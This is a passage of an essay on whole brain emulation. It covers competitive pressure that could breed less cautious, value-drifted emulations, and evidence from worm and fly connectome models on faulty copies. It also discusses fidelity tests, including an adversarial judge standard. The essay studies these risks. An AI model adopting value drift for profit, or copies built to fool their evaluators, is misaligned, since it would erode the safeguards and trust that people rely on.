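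Experimenters could limit the drift by searching slowly. They could give each improved generation years to study and correct the method before the next round, or stop after modest gains and let the improved minds look for a better approach. Either plan works only if everyone who could run a faster search agrees not to.

### Why rivals might adopt a risky change

Shulman gives a reason to doubt that they would agree. Like Hanson, he expects wages to fall to about the cost of an emulation's hardware. A human worker who is 5% less productive than a colleague today might lose a bonus, but an emulation in that position could no longer pay for the hardware it runs on. If an altered lineage produces 5% more on the same hardware, it can offer 5% more rent, and the unaltered emulations can't match the offer because they already spend everything they earn.

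An alteration that raises an emulation's output might also carry some risk of insanity or changed values in later years. An employer gets the extra output at once and may never have to deal with the damage. Shulman argues that competition could spread such changes through the whole population, even to firms that would rather have waited. He warns that the eventual result might be a population that earlier humans and emulations would have considered worthless. Salamon cites an essay by Nick Bostrom about a related possibility, that engineers might produce job skills separately from the other human qualities that now come with them.

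The company in the worked example could decide to test for caution, but in a market nobody makes that decision. Buyers reward the output they can see, so traits they can't see survive only if they help produce it or have no drawbacks. Hanson is right that many human habits help, but a habit may prevent only one disaster in ten years while slowing the work every day.

Improving emulations could be very profitable. A reader commenting on Overcoming Bias imagined a modified emulation that did the same work with 10% less processing power. If its copies paid 5% of their wages to the researchers who made it, those researchers would collect 5% of a whole industry's wages until somebody produced a better one. Such profits would attract more researchers and speed up the search for further improvements.

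Shulman argues that customers of this business could copy an improved emulation without a licence. They would have a stronger motive than today's software pirates, because labour makes up far more of a firm's costs than software does. An improved emulation that copied itself freely would also drive down its own wages, leaving little to pay for the experiments. Shulman thinks the researchers most likely to avoid both problems would be "superorganisms", groups of closely related emulations whose members put the group's aims before their own survival. Because the members share stable values, they could refrain from excess copying without courts to enforce it. If he is right, the experiments would continue despite a weak market in tweaks, but they would be concentrated in groups already unlike human families or firms.

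Hanson's account also gives emulations a reason to be cautious about alterations. He expects employers to rely on the reputations of clans of copies, so a clan would have a lot to lose if a popular tweak sent some of its members mad. Reputation protects against risks whose harm appears while people still remember who took them, but it works less well against a gradual change that every clan adopts in the same decade.

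### Parts of a brain without a person

Research on emulation might produce inhuman minds before anyone completes an emulation. In *The Technological Landscape Affecting Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), the physicist Daniel Eth distinguishes whole brain emulation from "neuromorphic" AGI, which borrows loosely from the brain's principles, and from AGI built from scratch. Neuromorphic AGI need not copy any particular person's brain.

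Salamon says emulation requires computer hardware, brain imaging, and enough neuroscience to interpret the images. All three would also speed up brain-like AI. She says she doesn't know whether emulation or brain-like AI would gain more, and that this is the part of her argument she is least sure of.

Researchers trying to emulate a whole brain would first need an accurate model of how one neuron changes over days, and then of how a patch of cortex learns. They would test both models long before they could emulate a person, and AI developers could use them straight away. A learning rule taken from human cortex might make an AI system much better at learning new skills, without giving it any of the memories or attachments that make Ines careful with patients.

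Developers could also use machine learning to fill the gaps in a partly understood brain model, rewarding the whole system for good results. This would make the system more capable but not more human, because many mechanisms can produce good results and only a few resemble those in a brain. Human psychology would therefore be a poor guide to such a system from the start.

A cautious project might try to avoid this by copying only the brain's fast dynamics and leaving out the update rules, but an emulation that can't form lasting memories would be of little use. The other way to contain the risk is to keep the research secret until the emulation is complete, which would mean hiding a very large scientific project for many years.

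The worry weakens if AI developers don't need brain parts. AI has advanced a long way since *The Age of Em* appeared in 2016, mostly without drawing on brain scans. That progress also makes it harder to accept Hanson's assumption that other AI will be less than halfway to human ability when emulations arrive. If AI reaches human ability by then, employers may have little reason to breed emulations.

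### How far a search could go

The worked example depends heavily on its assumption that one change in a hundred helps. If the average change still slows Ines by 4.65%, but the standard deviation is 1 point instead of 2, only about one change in 600,000 makes her faster. A company testing 10,000 copies a round would then need about sixty rounds, on average, to find one. Nobody knows the real proportion of helpful changes for a human brain. Some people have kept most of their abilities after losing large amounts of brain tissue, which suggests that many changes are survivable, but not that any are improvements.

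Changes that succeed in one region of the brain might also fail in others, or fail when combined. In the extropy-chat exchange, Hanson pointed out that nobody knows whether all parts of the brain are written in the same "language". If they aren't, experimenters would have to repeat much of the search for each region.

Slow effects would take a lot of labour and time to test. A one-day trial can't reveal a change that makes someone paranoid at sixty. Following 10,000 copies through thirty years of experience would take 300,000 years of emulated life per round, and eleven calendar days even at a thousand times human speed. Twenty rounds would take seven months, a large part of the one or two years that Hanson expects the age of emulations to last. The company could save most of the labour by giving the long test only to the best few copies, but each round would still take eleven days. Competitors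 running at the same speed would live through thirty years in that time, so the company would be under pressure to sell after a short trial.

This view differs from Hanson's on how readily experimenters will keep finding useful changes. Both sides accept that nobody will understand the brain well enough to redesign it, that experimenters will find some tweaks anyway, and that competition will spread the profitable ones. *Variations*, a chapter of *The Age of Em*, predicts an initial burst of exploration, after which the range of workable tweaks grows slowly and perhaps adds little value. Shulman expects improvements to accumulate from one generation to the next. Neither Hanson nor Shulman has data on how quickly the gains would shrink.

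Changing the worked example shows how much the outcome depends on this. Suppose each round's best gain is only four-fifths of the one before, because later changes do more damage on average. Twenty rounds then raise Ines's speed by about 16% instead of 80%. But if the changes vary as much as before, her caution still falls by 2.3% a round. If the company stopped after ten rounds, she would be 14% faster and a fifth less cautious. So Hanson could be right that tweaks add little to output and still be wrong that the tweaked minds stay close to their sources. His forecast is more likely to hold if owners stop searching early, or if productive traits and human ones mostly rise and fall together.

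Governments might forbid the experiments, but Shulman thinks a country that allowed them could soon dominate those that didn't, because an economy of emulations might double every few weeks. He suggests that emulations might eventually enforce a worldwide agreement, and that in the meantime people should select, test and bring up the first emulations with care, so that they have good values before competitive pressure grows.

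The emulations might also refuse. Shulman cites a 2009 survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives being destroyed and exactly rebuilt elsewhere, while slightly fewer thought the person dies. He notes that the question covered only a person's own future, not other copies made from the same original. The question also assumed a perfect copy. In the company's search, about 9,900 of every 10,000 copies of Ines start work slower than she was, and some of them are ill.

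Ines might well say no to that. But the search needs only one capable person who agrees, and people who can accept thousands of damaged copies of themselves may be less cautious than most. Because the first scans would destroy the brain, the first emulations would come from people willing to take large risks. After the first round, the company would be asking for consent from a mind it had altered, and the changes might have removed her objections.

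## The view that the first emulations would be faulty copies, and what animal models show

Hanson and Shulman disagree about what would happen to emulations once they existed, but both assume that an emulation would work as its source did. Other writers doubt that the first ones would. They expect engineers to leave something out or get something wrong, and to have great trouble finding out what.

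Steven Byrnes, who studies the brain's algorithms because he worries about AI safety, bases his doubts on parts of the brain that have proved hard to model. *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* bases similar doubts on the rules of learning. Its author, who posts on the forum LessWrong as djbinder, wrote it with help from an AI model but says all the ideas are their own. Computer models of worms, flies and other animals partly test both arguments.

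### Parts that surprise the people who model them

Byrnes expects that emulating a human brain, if anyone ever does it, will require reverse-engineering it, or working out what each part is for. He doubts Hanson's plan, which is to model each type of cell and run the result without that understanding.

One of his examples is the release of breast milk. While a baby suckles, certain neurons in the hypothalamus, a region that controls hormones, fire together in a burst every few minutes. Each burst sends a pulse of the hormone oxytocin into the blood, which makes the breast release milk. The neuroscientist Gareth Leng and his group took decades to explain how the neurons time their bursts, although they could reach the cells easily and knew the pattern they were trying to explain. In their 2008 model, the bursts depend on chemicals that the neurons release from their dendrites, the branches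 that normally receive signals. These chemicals drift through the surrounding tissue instead of crossing a synapse. An engineer who knew only the cells and their connections would probably leave out the chemicals and get no pulses, unlike one who understood the cells' purpose and could program a pulse every few minutes during suckling.

In Byrnes's second example, an animal that eats something new and feels sick a few hours later learns to avoid that food, but it doesn't if the sickness comes within minutes or after several days. Adaikkan and Rosenblum reported a likely mechanism in 2015. A new taste starts two chemical processes in neurons of the insular cortex, which handles taste. Both begin 15 to 30 minutes after the meal, and one ends after about three hours and the other after about eight. If a laboratory tested these neurons on the assumption that their behaviour depends only on the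 last few seconds of input, the data would make no sense, because the same cell would respond differently depending on what the animal had eaten that morning.

Byrnes also doubts that the brain combines a few kinds of parts into a great many circuits. If it did, copying a brain without understanding it would look easier than understanding it, because engineers would need to measure only the parts. He suspects that there are about as many kinds of parts as circuits. In the thalamus, a relay station deep in the brain, some synapses join three neurons instead of two, and one of the three sends signals from its dendrites. Many receptors start a chain of reactions inside the cell that can change its learning rules, or the activity of its genes, hours later. The number of circuits with distinct jobs can hardly exceed a few thousand, because about 20,000 genes have to specify all of them and build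 the rest of the body too. If he is right, understanding the brain might take no more work than measuring its parts.

Both numbers are guesses, and a handful of odd cases can't show how common such cases are. An emulated pharmacist, for example, could do the job without being able to release milk. Byrnes accepts that any one example may not matter, but he thinks ordinary thought probably relies on similar mechanisms. For instance, people seem to find it easier to use an idea they had three hours ago than one they last had yesterday, and a short recording from a cell would miss whatever causes this. Researchers did eventually explain his examples, at least partly, so the examples are better evidence that progress will be slow and faulty than that copying is impossible.

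The animal models also show why faults would be hard to find. Leng's group could keep revising its model because it knew what the pulses looked like, but nobody knows what correct activity would look like in most circuits of the human brain. If an emulation of Ines, the hospital pharmacist, woke up confused, the engineers would know that something was wrong but not where among the 86 billion neurons.

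One way around this is to avoid cataloguing the brain's parts. Researchers could fill a mouse's enclosure with cameras and sensors, then train an artificial network in a virtual copy of the enclosure until the network behaved like the mouse. The network would be a simulation in Sandberg and Bostrom's sense, and it could go wrong in any situation the recordings had not covered.

Byrnes's argument creates a second difficulty for Hanson. If engineers have to understand a brain before they can copy it, they will also know how to redesign it. Byrnes would prefer an emulation that nobody understood, because most changes to it would break it. He expects reverse-engineering to lead to riskier experiments, such as growing a cortex with ten times as many neurons, or replacing a person's inborn drives with a single drive to raise a company's share price. If Byrnes is right, human emulations would arrive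 later than Hanson expects and stay human for less time.

### Copies that learn by the wrong rules

The memo's author is more hopeful about fast dynamics than about update rules, the rules by which synapses and cells change with experience. People who lose large amounts of brain tissue can often still think and speak, which suggests that fast dynamics tolerate a lot of error. But small chemical changes, such as those from some common drugs or a variant of one gene, measurably affect memory, emotion or style of thinking. The author concludes that an emulation with slightly wrong update rules would probably be coherent and resemble its source, but would drift away in learning, emotional control and personality, as a person might over years of taking a drug. Wrong rules might also push it into states that no living brain can reach, with unpredictable results.

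An injury removes some cells and leaves the rest working normally, whereas a drug reaches every cell that has the right receptor. The comparison may therefore reflect the difference between local and widespread changes rather than between fast dynamics and update rules. Several of these drugs also affect both fast dynamics and update rules. Benzodiazepines, which are sedatives, strengthen fast inhibitory signals within minutes, which causes memory loss. A widespread error in the fast dynamics could be just as harmful as one in the update rules.

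The memo's claim that little has been measured is better supported. To write an update rule, a modeller needs many observations of how a neuron of a given type and state changed over a given time in response to given inputs. Scans of whole living brains can't supply these, because each measurement averages over thousands or millions of neurons and many different rules would fit the average. Researchers could instead grow neurons in dishes, stimulate them and take them apart at set times. By the memo's estimate, a million such measurements would cost about $100 million and a hundred million would cost $5–10 billion, but nobody knows how many modellers would need. Simulating the molecules inside a synapse would avoid the need to grow neurons, but at present each simulated measurement would cost 1,000 to 10,000 times as much as a real one.

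The memo also gives a reason for optimism, which is that most differences between people probably lie in their wiring and not in their update rules. If so, scientists would need to work out the rules only once, then adjust them for each person's genes. But a mistake in the rules would affect every emulation, and comparing emulations would not reveal it.

A missing measurement could also ruin a scan. Engineers might destroy a human brain by slicing it, then discover that some protein they hadn't recorded mattered. The author therefore thinks engineers would need to copy at least one complete mouse first, and probably many.

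### Worms

The roundworm *C. elegans* ought to be the easiest animal to emulate, because it has only 302 neurons and biologists have had its connectome for nearly four decades. *OpenWorm*, a 2018 overview of an open project of that name, describes joining a model of the worm's neurons to a model of its soft body in fluid or gel. In *Dynamic Worm*, Shlizerman and Kim (2019) simulated 279 of the neurons and the muscles they drive. When they injected simulated currents into chosen neurons and pushed on the simulated body, the model produced movements typical of a worm.

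The 2026 memo describes BAAIWorm as the most advanced simulation of a whole organism so far. It reproduces basic movement, but its synapses stay fixed, so it can't learn, and it doesn't represent any individual worm. *From small brains to smart machines*, a 2026 review, describes a similar model, which combines the shapes and connections of the worm's neurons with its muscles and natural surroundings.

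Reproducing a worm's crawl is a weak test of such models, because a modeller who knows what crawling looks like can keep adjusting the settings until the right wave runs down the body. Predicting a measurement that wasn't used to build the model is harder. *Predicting and controlling nonlinear neuro-mechanical locomotion dynamics* (2026) reports a test of this kind, in which a model learned from recordings of real worms had to predict movement from neural activity that the researchers had held back. But each experiment records only some of the worm's neurons, so the researchers assumed that each neuron's activity depends on what the body is doing and that the neurons are otherwise independent of one another. This assumption works for predicting movement, but a model that leaves out how neurons affect each other isn't an emulation.

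### Flies that taste and see

Fly models have done better. *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (Shiu, Sterne and colleagues, 2024) simulated about 127,000 neurons from an adult fruit fly's brain. Each model neuron adds up its incoming signals, lets some of the total leak away, and fires when the total crosses a threshold. The neurons all use the same equations and settings, and differ only in their connections and in whether they excite or inhibit other neurons. The modellers took every number from earlier research except one, the strength per synapse.

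They then tried to predict which neurons make a fly extend its proboscis, the tube through which it feeds. In living flies, they used light to switch on each of 106 types of neuron separately. The model predicted that 11 types would produce the movement, and 10 did. It predicted that the other 95 would not, but 4 did. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But because only 14 types produced the movement, predicting "no movement" every time would have been right for 87% of them.

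Of the model's 164 predictions that Shiu and colleagues could check, 91% were correct, or 84% without the 106-type experiment. Experiments also confirmed the model's prediction that one group of taste neurons, which respond to low salt, would suppress feeding. Researchers had thought these neurons attracted flies to food. The wiring mattered, since sugar activated the feeding neuron in every simulation with the true connection strengths but in only 1 of 100 after the modellers shuffled them.

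This result supports Hanson's view. Real neurons vary in shape, chemistry and firing pattern, but a model that ignores nearly all of this variation predicts how taste controls feeding. At least in these circuits, a simple description of neurons seems able to replace much of the fine detail.

The model failed on some inhibitory neurons because its neurons are silent until stimulated, and inhibiting a silent neuron has no effect. It also failed on a type of neuron that seems to act through a neuropeptide, a signalling molecule that the model leaves out. Shiu and colleagues expect poor predictions wherever such chemicals matter. They point out that the connectome also poorly predicts how activity spreads in living worms, apparently because some signals travel outside the synapses.

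Others have trained the parameters that a connectome doesn't supply. Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, took the wiring of the fly's visual system, adjusted the remaining parameters until the network could detect motion, and then compared its neurons with real ones. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, a 2026 paper on artificial networks, models of this kind accurately predict neural responses across dozens of experimental conditions. If that holds for other brain regions, engineers who know what a region does could use that knowledge to fill gaps in the scan. Byrnes could fairly point out that this is reverse-engineering, because the modellers had to know that the circuit detects motion.

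Seung (2024), in *Predicting visual function by interpreting a neuronal wiring diagram*, tried the reverse, inferring the purpose of cells from their wiring. He predicted that six types of cell in the fly's visual system help it to see shapes, and that some of these types respond to the orientation of what the fly sees. He published the predictions before anyone had tested them.

### Flies with bodies

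A nervous system normally controls a body, and the body's movements change what the senses pick up. Minnick, Gonzalez-Ferrer and colleagues (2026), in *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome*, simulated 172,433 neurons from one fly's brain and nerve cord (the equivalent of a spinal cord). They kept the settings of the earlier fly model and did no training.

They first stimulated 15 pathways whose roles biologists already know, after writing down what would count as success. Seven passed, four failed, and four partly worked, for instance only after the team added a missing part or some background activity. A pathway could generally activate its target if it supplied at least 2% of the target's incoming synapses. One partial success involved the neuron that triggers a fly's escape jump. In a living fly, it drives the jump muscle's motor neuron largely through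 an electrical junction, but the connectome records only chemical synapses. When the team added the junction by hand, the pathway worked.

The team then put the network in a simulated body and had it search for the sources of smells. The fly reached 95% of the 32 sources. After the researchers shuffled the connections, keeping each neuron's number of connections and their signs, the fly reached 18%. A random walk at the same speed would have reached about 7%.

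The network did less of the navigating than these figures suggest. A rule written by the researchers compares the smell on the left and right and turns the body accordingly. The rule takes one main number from the connectome, the balance between neurons that favour approach and neurons that favour avoidance. When the researchers fixed this number by hand in an arena with three sources, a fly without its mushroom body, the insect brain's centre for learning about smells, reached all three every time, and a fly with shuffled wiring reached 2.55 on average. The experiment therefore shows that the real wiring produces the right balance, but not that it can steer a fly.

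Minnick and colleagues cite an even clearer warning from other research. Engineers connected a worm's connectome to a fly's body through a decoder, software that turns neural activity into movement. They trained the decoder to imitate real flies, and the body walked like a fly even though the connectome came from a worm.

That result matters for judging companies' claims. *The Promise and the Paradox* (2026), an essay on a personal website, states as fact that Eon Systems achieved the first whole-brain emulation controlling a simulated body in March 2026. Philip Shiu, lead author of the 2024 fly model, now works at the company. The claim is unverified, and a video of a walking body would not be enough to support it. A convincing test would compare the real connectome with a shuffled one, using the same body and controller.

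### Flies that learn

Most of these models can't learn, so they can't be used to test the main worry in the memo. Two recent fly models can learn, though only at one class of synapse. In a living fly, each smell activates a small share of the Kenyon cells, which are neurons in the mushroom body. If the fly is punished at about the same time, dopamine weakens the synapses from those active cells to the neurons that promote approach, and the fly starts to avoid the smell.

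Asis (2026), in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model*, added this rule to a simulation of a whole fly brain. The model has no sense of pain, so he delivered punishment by stimulating dopamine neurons directly. After 30 pairings of a smell with this punishment, the approach neurons' response to that smell fell from 11.3 spikes a second to 0.3, while their response to other smells hardly changed. The same simulated brain then learned to avoid a second smell 85.5% as strongly as an untrained one did, and kept most of what it had learned about the first.

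Asis also compared two rules, both based on measurements in living flies. Under the first, dopamine can only weaken a synapse. Under the second, dopamine that arrives before the smell strengthens the synapse instead. In a simulated body, a fly using the second rule learned to avoid a smell, unlearned this and learned it again in all four cycles. A fly using the first rule got stuck after one cycle, so an observer who watched only the first lesson could easily have missed the difference.

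Other choices mattered as much as the rule. One was whether to keep connections made of fewer than five synapses, as Shiu and colleagues had done. When Asis dropped them, learning the second smell erased 2.3 times as much of the first memory as an equal period of rest did. When he kept them, it erased 0.67 times as much. Each figure comes from a single run, but the change reversed the answer to whether new memories damage old ones. Reducing the strength multiplier for another class of synapse from 8 to 6 cut learning of the second smell to about a quarter of its previous level.

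These results fit the memo's picture of a copy that seems sound at first and goes wrong as it learns, but they are limited evidence for it. One independent researcher produced them, his repeated runs all used the same simulated brain, and he hasn't released the code for the relearning test. The rule that got stuck leaves out a whole process, which is a much larger error than those in the memo's "slightly wrong" rules. He also had no relearning data from living flies, so his scores show how the rules differ but not which is closer to a fly.

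Both fly models also had trouble with the fast dynamics, which the memo expects to be manageable. In a living fly, 5–10% of Kenyon cells respond to a given smell. In Minnick and colleagues' network, 68% responded, and they kept firing after the smell had gone. Punishment then taught the model fly to avoid a smell even when the smell was absent. The fault came from a class of neurons that work partly through electrical junctions, and the team corrected it by reducing those neurons' chemical synapses to 15% of their strength. After that, only model flies that had met the smell and the punishment together learned to avoid the smell. The error in the fast dynamics had ruined learning even though the learning rule was the same throughout.

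Asis solved the same problem differently. He made 44 of these neurons inhibit their neighbours instead of exciting them, and made another class of synapse eight times stronger. Both repairs produced flies that learned about particular smells. Neither matches the biology exactly, and success at the task can't show which is closer.

### Fish and mice

Larval zebrafish suit a stricter test because they are small and transparent. Researchers can record nearly all the neurons in a larva's brain by making active cells glow, although the glow is too slow to show every spike. By September 2025, according to Zanichelli and colleagues, laboratories had also imaged several whole larval brains finely enough to see synapses and were checking the tracing. Researchers could test a model built from both kinds of data against the activity of the same fish. Such matched data are still extremely rare in any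 species, and Zanichelli and colleagues say that even the existing sets often lack the molecular detail a model would need.

Nobody has a complete connectome of a mouse. The best partial one covers a piece of visual cortex, where researchers have linked the positions, connections and activity of nearly 12,000 excitatory neurons. *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap* describes artificial networks that start from this wiring and do better on decision tasks than networks without it. That suggests the wiring is useful for computation, but the comparison doesn't test whether a network behaves like the mouse.

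| Model | Main check | Does it learn from experience? | Whose brain? |
|---|---|---|---|
| BAAIWorm | Basic movement | No | A generic worm |
| Shiu and colleagues | Effects of switching neurons on or off in living flies | No | One fly's wiring, tested on other flies |
| Lappalainen and colleagues | Responses of visual neurons | No, it trains beforehand | A generic fly's visual system |
| Minnick and colleagues | Known pathways and finding smells | At one class of synapse | One fly's wiring, tested on typical fly behaviour |
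| Asis | Avoiding a punished smell | At one class of synapse | One fly's wiring, tested against control runs |

None of these checks tested whether a model resembles the scanned animal more than it resembles another of the same species, which is what Sandberg and Bostrom require of an individual emulation. The fly models come from particular flies, but those flies were killed for the scan, and nobody had recorded what they had learned. Even a score of 100% on every test in the table would therefore not show whether a scan preserves one animal's memories or temperament.

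### What a wiring diagram leaves open

In 2004, Astrid Prinz, Dirk Bucher and Eve Marder studied computer models of the neurons that drive a rhythm in the stomachs of crabs and lobsters, a much smaller circuit than those in the fly models. They varied the strengths of the synapses and the electrical properties of the cells, and found that very different settings gave similar rhythms. The two repairs to the fly models are later examples of the same effect.

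A loop of two neurons shows how this can happen. Suppose neurons A and B excite each other, and a connectome shows that each synapse passes on half of the sender's activity. The connectome doesn't show each cell's gain, which is how strongly it responds to what it receives. Each trip around the loop multiplies the activity by:

0.5 × (gain of A) × 0.5 × (gain of B)

If both gains are 2, the result is 1, and the activity continues indefinitely. If A has a gain of 1 and B a gain of 4, both cells have changed, but the changes balance and the result is still 1. If A has a gain of 2 and B a gain of 1.9, the result is 0.95, and only 8% of the activity is left after fifty trips. A small unbalanced error can therefore silence the loop even when larger errors that balance each other would be harmless.

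Hanson's supporters can take encouragement from this, because if many combinations of settings work, engineers need to find only one. Living brains presumably don't depend on exact values either. Doubters can reply that a copy may then match its source's behavior with the wrong settings. Suppose a drug adds 1 to the gain of both cells in each of the two loops, which until then behaved identically. The loop with gains of 2 and 2 now multiplies its activity by 2.25 on every trip, and the loop with gains of 1 and 4 multiplies it by 2.5. An emulation that passed every test on its first day could likewise react to a tweak, or to a year of experience, differently from its source.

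Larger networks have the same ambiguity. Schuecker, Schmidt and colleagues (2017) note in *Fundamental Activity Constraints Lead to Specific Interpretations of the Connectome* that even the best data on connections can't fix all the settings of a realistic network of spiking neurons, so modellers have to use what they know about normal brain activity to choose among the possibilities. *A Drosophila Whole-Connectome Network Can Learn Human-Designed Cognitive Tasks* (2026) illustrates how much freedom remains. The network kept the fly's pattern of connections, but training adjusted one number for each connection until the network could add numbers such as 38 and 45, which real flies can't do.

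The exact wiring still matters a good deal, as the shuffled flies showed. *A frozen rate operator from the complete larval connectome* (2026) models a fly larva's brain and reports that the overall size of the brain's response depends mostly on how many connections each neuron has and how strong they are, while the route a particular input takes depends on exactly which neurons connect. Filling gaps in a human scan with typical wiring from other people could therefore produce an emulation with normal levels of activity but signals that go to the wrong places.

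Recordings can remove some of the ambiguity. In *Prediction of neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks* (2025), Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar examined how many neurons must be recorded. According to *Pretraining of Embodied Recurrent Networks Bridges the Gap*, which summarises their theory, one wiring diagram allows many patterns of activity, but recording a small subset of the neurons can determine which pattern occurs. In the loop of two neurons, someone who recorded only A would see whether its activity lasted or faded, and could conclude that B's did the same.

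This is encouraging for emulation, because nobody expects to record every neuron in a human brain. If recordings from a small sample can determine the rest, a scan and some well-placed electrodes might be enough.

But somebody would have to make the recordings while the person was alive, and choose the right neurons before the scan revealed the wiring. Passive recording might not be enough. Recording A alone can't distinguish gains of 2 and 2 from gains of 1 and 4, so an experimenter would have to force B to fire at a known rate and measure A's response. Zanichelli and colleagues say that passive recordings often fail to settle a model's parameters, and *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome*, a 2024 analysis of the fly brain, also calls for experiments that disturb neurons to measure how far signals spread. Surgeons could safely disturb neurons in only a few places in a healthy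 person's brain.

The theory also treats the wiring diagram as fixed, but a brain's connections change as it learns. Even a sample that determined every fast response in Ines's brain would give little information about how her synapses would change over her first year as an emulation.

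## How much error a copy can carry, and how it could be tested

No scan or recording will give every setting in Ines's brain exactly, so any emulation of her would contain errors. Some would be too small to stand out from the brain's ordinary noise, but others might change her character. The hospital would want to know whether the emulation had any of the second kind before letting it fill a prescription.

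### Why an exact match is out of reach

In a chaotic system, such as the weather, tiny differences in the starting state grow exponentially. Sandberg and Bostrom point out that even three connected neurons can behave chaotically, so they think it very plausible that the brain contains chaotic dynamics. An error of size e at the start then grows, after a time t, to roughly:

e × exp(λt)

Here λ is the rate of growth. The emulation has lost track of its source once the error reaches some size D, about as large as the difference between two ordinary states of the same brain. That happens at:

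t = ln(D/e) / λ

A scan a thousand times more accurate divides e by 1,000, which adds only ln(1,000)/λ, or about 6.9/λ, to this time. Nobody knows λ for a whole human brain. If it were 1 per second, the better scan would keep the emulation matching its source for about seven more seconds, and a scan a million times more accurate would add about fourteen. If errors grew a hundred times more slowly, the first scan would still add less than twelve minutes. The exact order in which neurons fire would soon differ between the emulation and its source, whatever the engineers did.

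The formula holds only while the error is small. The error stops growing once the two brains differ as much as one brain differs from itself at different moments, so chaos doesn't by itself turn the emulation into somebody else. Ines's own day would have gone differently if one synapse had failed to release its neurotransmitter at breakfast, but synapses fail at random all the time without making her a different person.

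This is why Sandberg and Bostrom ask only that a copy behave as the original brain might have. They suggest it would if the model's errors were smaller than the brain's own noise.

Brunet (2026), in *Identity from the Outside*, a conceptual paper about AI imitations of people, calls a similar idea "same climate, different weather". Forecasters can say how often it rains in October, but not whether it will rain on a particular day next October. A copy has the right climate if it gives each possible response with the same probability as its source would, given the same history and situation. The definition has to include the situation because two pharmacists might each query one prescription in fifty, but one queries unusual doses and the other queries prescriptions from doctors she dislikes. Brunet adds that it would be wrong to judge a copy by what its source did six months later, because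 the source wouldn't have done the same thing again either.

This standard is hard to turn into a test. Ines lives each six months only once, so testers would have to estimate the range of things she might have done from her behaviour in similar situations, and the estimate would depend on which situations they counted as similar. Zanichelli and colleagues say the noise standard is still more of a conceptual proposal than a working benchmark. The standard also doesn't specify which noise to measure. The voltage of a neuron, the time Ines takes to answer a question and her readiness to admit a mistake all vary by different amounts. An error well within the normal variation in voltage could still push her readiness to admit a mistake outside its normal range.

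### Errors that point the same way

In *Faithful simulation* (2016), the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky imagines asking a powerful AI to scan a person and run a simulation of them. He accepts that chaos rules out an exact match, but he doesn't want "some tiny systematic skew" in the AI's model of serotonin, a neuromodulator, to turn the simulated person into a psychopath. Checking each synapse separately might not catch the skew, because every synapse could release slightly too much serotonin and still pass. Errors in both directions would largely cancel, but errors all in the same direction could add up to a large effect.

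When a neuron adds up N active inputs of equal strength, independent errors in those inputs partly cancel. If each input is off by a typical fraction s, the sum is typically off by a fraction s/√N. If all the inputs are off by the same fraction b, nothing cancels, and the sum is also off by b.

| Active inputs | Typical shift in the sum from independent 10% errors | Shift from a shared 1% error |
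|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 1% | 1% |
| 10,000 | 0.1% | 1% |

With 100 active inputs, independent errors of 10% at each input typically change the sum by 1%, as much as a shared error of 1% does. With 10,000 inputs, the shared error has ten times the effect of the independent ones. If the 10% errors have a correlation of even 0.01 with one another, the typical error in the sum never falls below 1%, however many inputs there are.

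The same arithmetic suggests that averaging over many synapses is a better check than examining them one at a time. With 10% noise, an engineer would need about 400 measurements of each synapse to detect a 1% error. But an average over 10,000 synapses would be uncertain by only 0.1%, so a shared error of 1% would be easy to detect. The engineer would need to know which quantity to average and its true value in the living brain.

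Emulations would be prone to errors shared by many cells or synapses, because engineers would use one formula for all those of the same type. *Functional Tests Guide Complex "Fidelity" Tradeoffs in Whole-Brain Emulation* (Linssen and Koene, 2025) describes two other sources of shared error. One is simulating time in steps that are too long, which makes neurons fire together when they shouldn't. Engineers could detect this by rerunning the emulation with shorter steps, though halving the step doubles the computation. The other is failing to detect synapses, as manual checks suggested had happened in a reconstruction of a fly larva's brain. If software overlooked faint synapses throughout a human brain, connections would be weaker everywhere in the emulation. Linssen and Koene think this could erase or distort memories. Rerunning the emulation wouldn't reveal the error, because the same synapses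 would be missing each time.

None of this shows that a 1% shift would matter. In the loop of two neurons described earlier, a 5% change in one cell's gain was enough to silence the activity, so a finely balanced circuit could magnify a small shift. But living neurons partly correct such shifts by becoming more or less sensitive when their activity strays from its usual level, and an emulation that copied this process well might do the same. Many people take antidepressants that raise serotonin between cells across the brain, and most remain recognisably themselves. Yudkowsky offers the psychopath as an illustration and gives no evidence that so small a change would produce one. His objection is more convincing as a criticism of testing, because every part of an emulation could pass its own check and the whole could still be wrong.

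He would still prefer to test parts, because testing a whole emulation means running it. An AI that ran millions of trial versions for ten seconds each might be creating millions of people and then killing them. He hopes for a criterion that engineers could apply to pieces no larger than, say, two interacting columns of cortex. But testing small pieces is also the method most likely to miss a shared error, because such an error is least visible there.

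Yudkowsky also argues that every standard of fidelity depends on a judgement about what matters. One could say that a brain computes whether the number of synaptic events so far is odd or even. Any emulation would soon get that wrong, and nobody would mind. They would mind if it got Ines's caution wrong, because they value that trait, and a test has to include that judgement.

### A judge as able as the modeller

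In a comment below Yudkowsky's essay, Paul Christiano, who also works on AI alignment, proposed that a copy is adequate if a judge who sees only inputs and outputs finds it hard to tell from its source. Because the difficulty depends on the judge, Christiano would have the modeller try to fool an equally competent one. A weaker judge might miss serious faults, while a judge with unlimited ability would reject every copy over some trivial difference.

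This standard avoids the problem of chaos because the judge looks for answers the source might have given, not just those it did give. It relies on the judge learning to notice the differences that matter. Christiano thought this would probably be easy for a powerful AI if a difference was really important, but expected Yudkowsky to consider it far too hard to count on. Christiano also suggested letting the judge request measurements from inside the simulated brain, but doubted that they would help.

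The number of answers the judge sees matters as much as the judge's ability. Suppose Ines rates the risk of prescriptions on a scale from 0 to 100, and her rating of the same prescription varies from day to day with a standard deviation of 10 points. Her emulation varies just as much but rates every prescription one point lower on average, a difference of 0.1 standard deviations. An ideal judge knows both patterns exactly, sees n independent ratings that all come from Ines or all from the emulation, and has to say which. If the ratings follow a bell curve, the judge is right with probability:

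Φ(0.05 × √n)

Φ(z) is the share of a bell curve that lies below a point z standard deviations above its average.

| Answers seen | Accuracy of an ideal judge |
|---|---|
| 1 | 52% |
| 10 | 56% |
| 100 | 69% |
| 1,000 | 94% |

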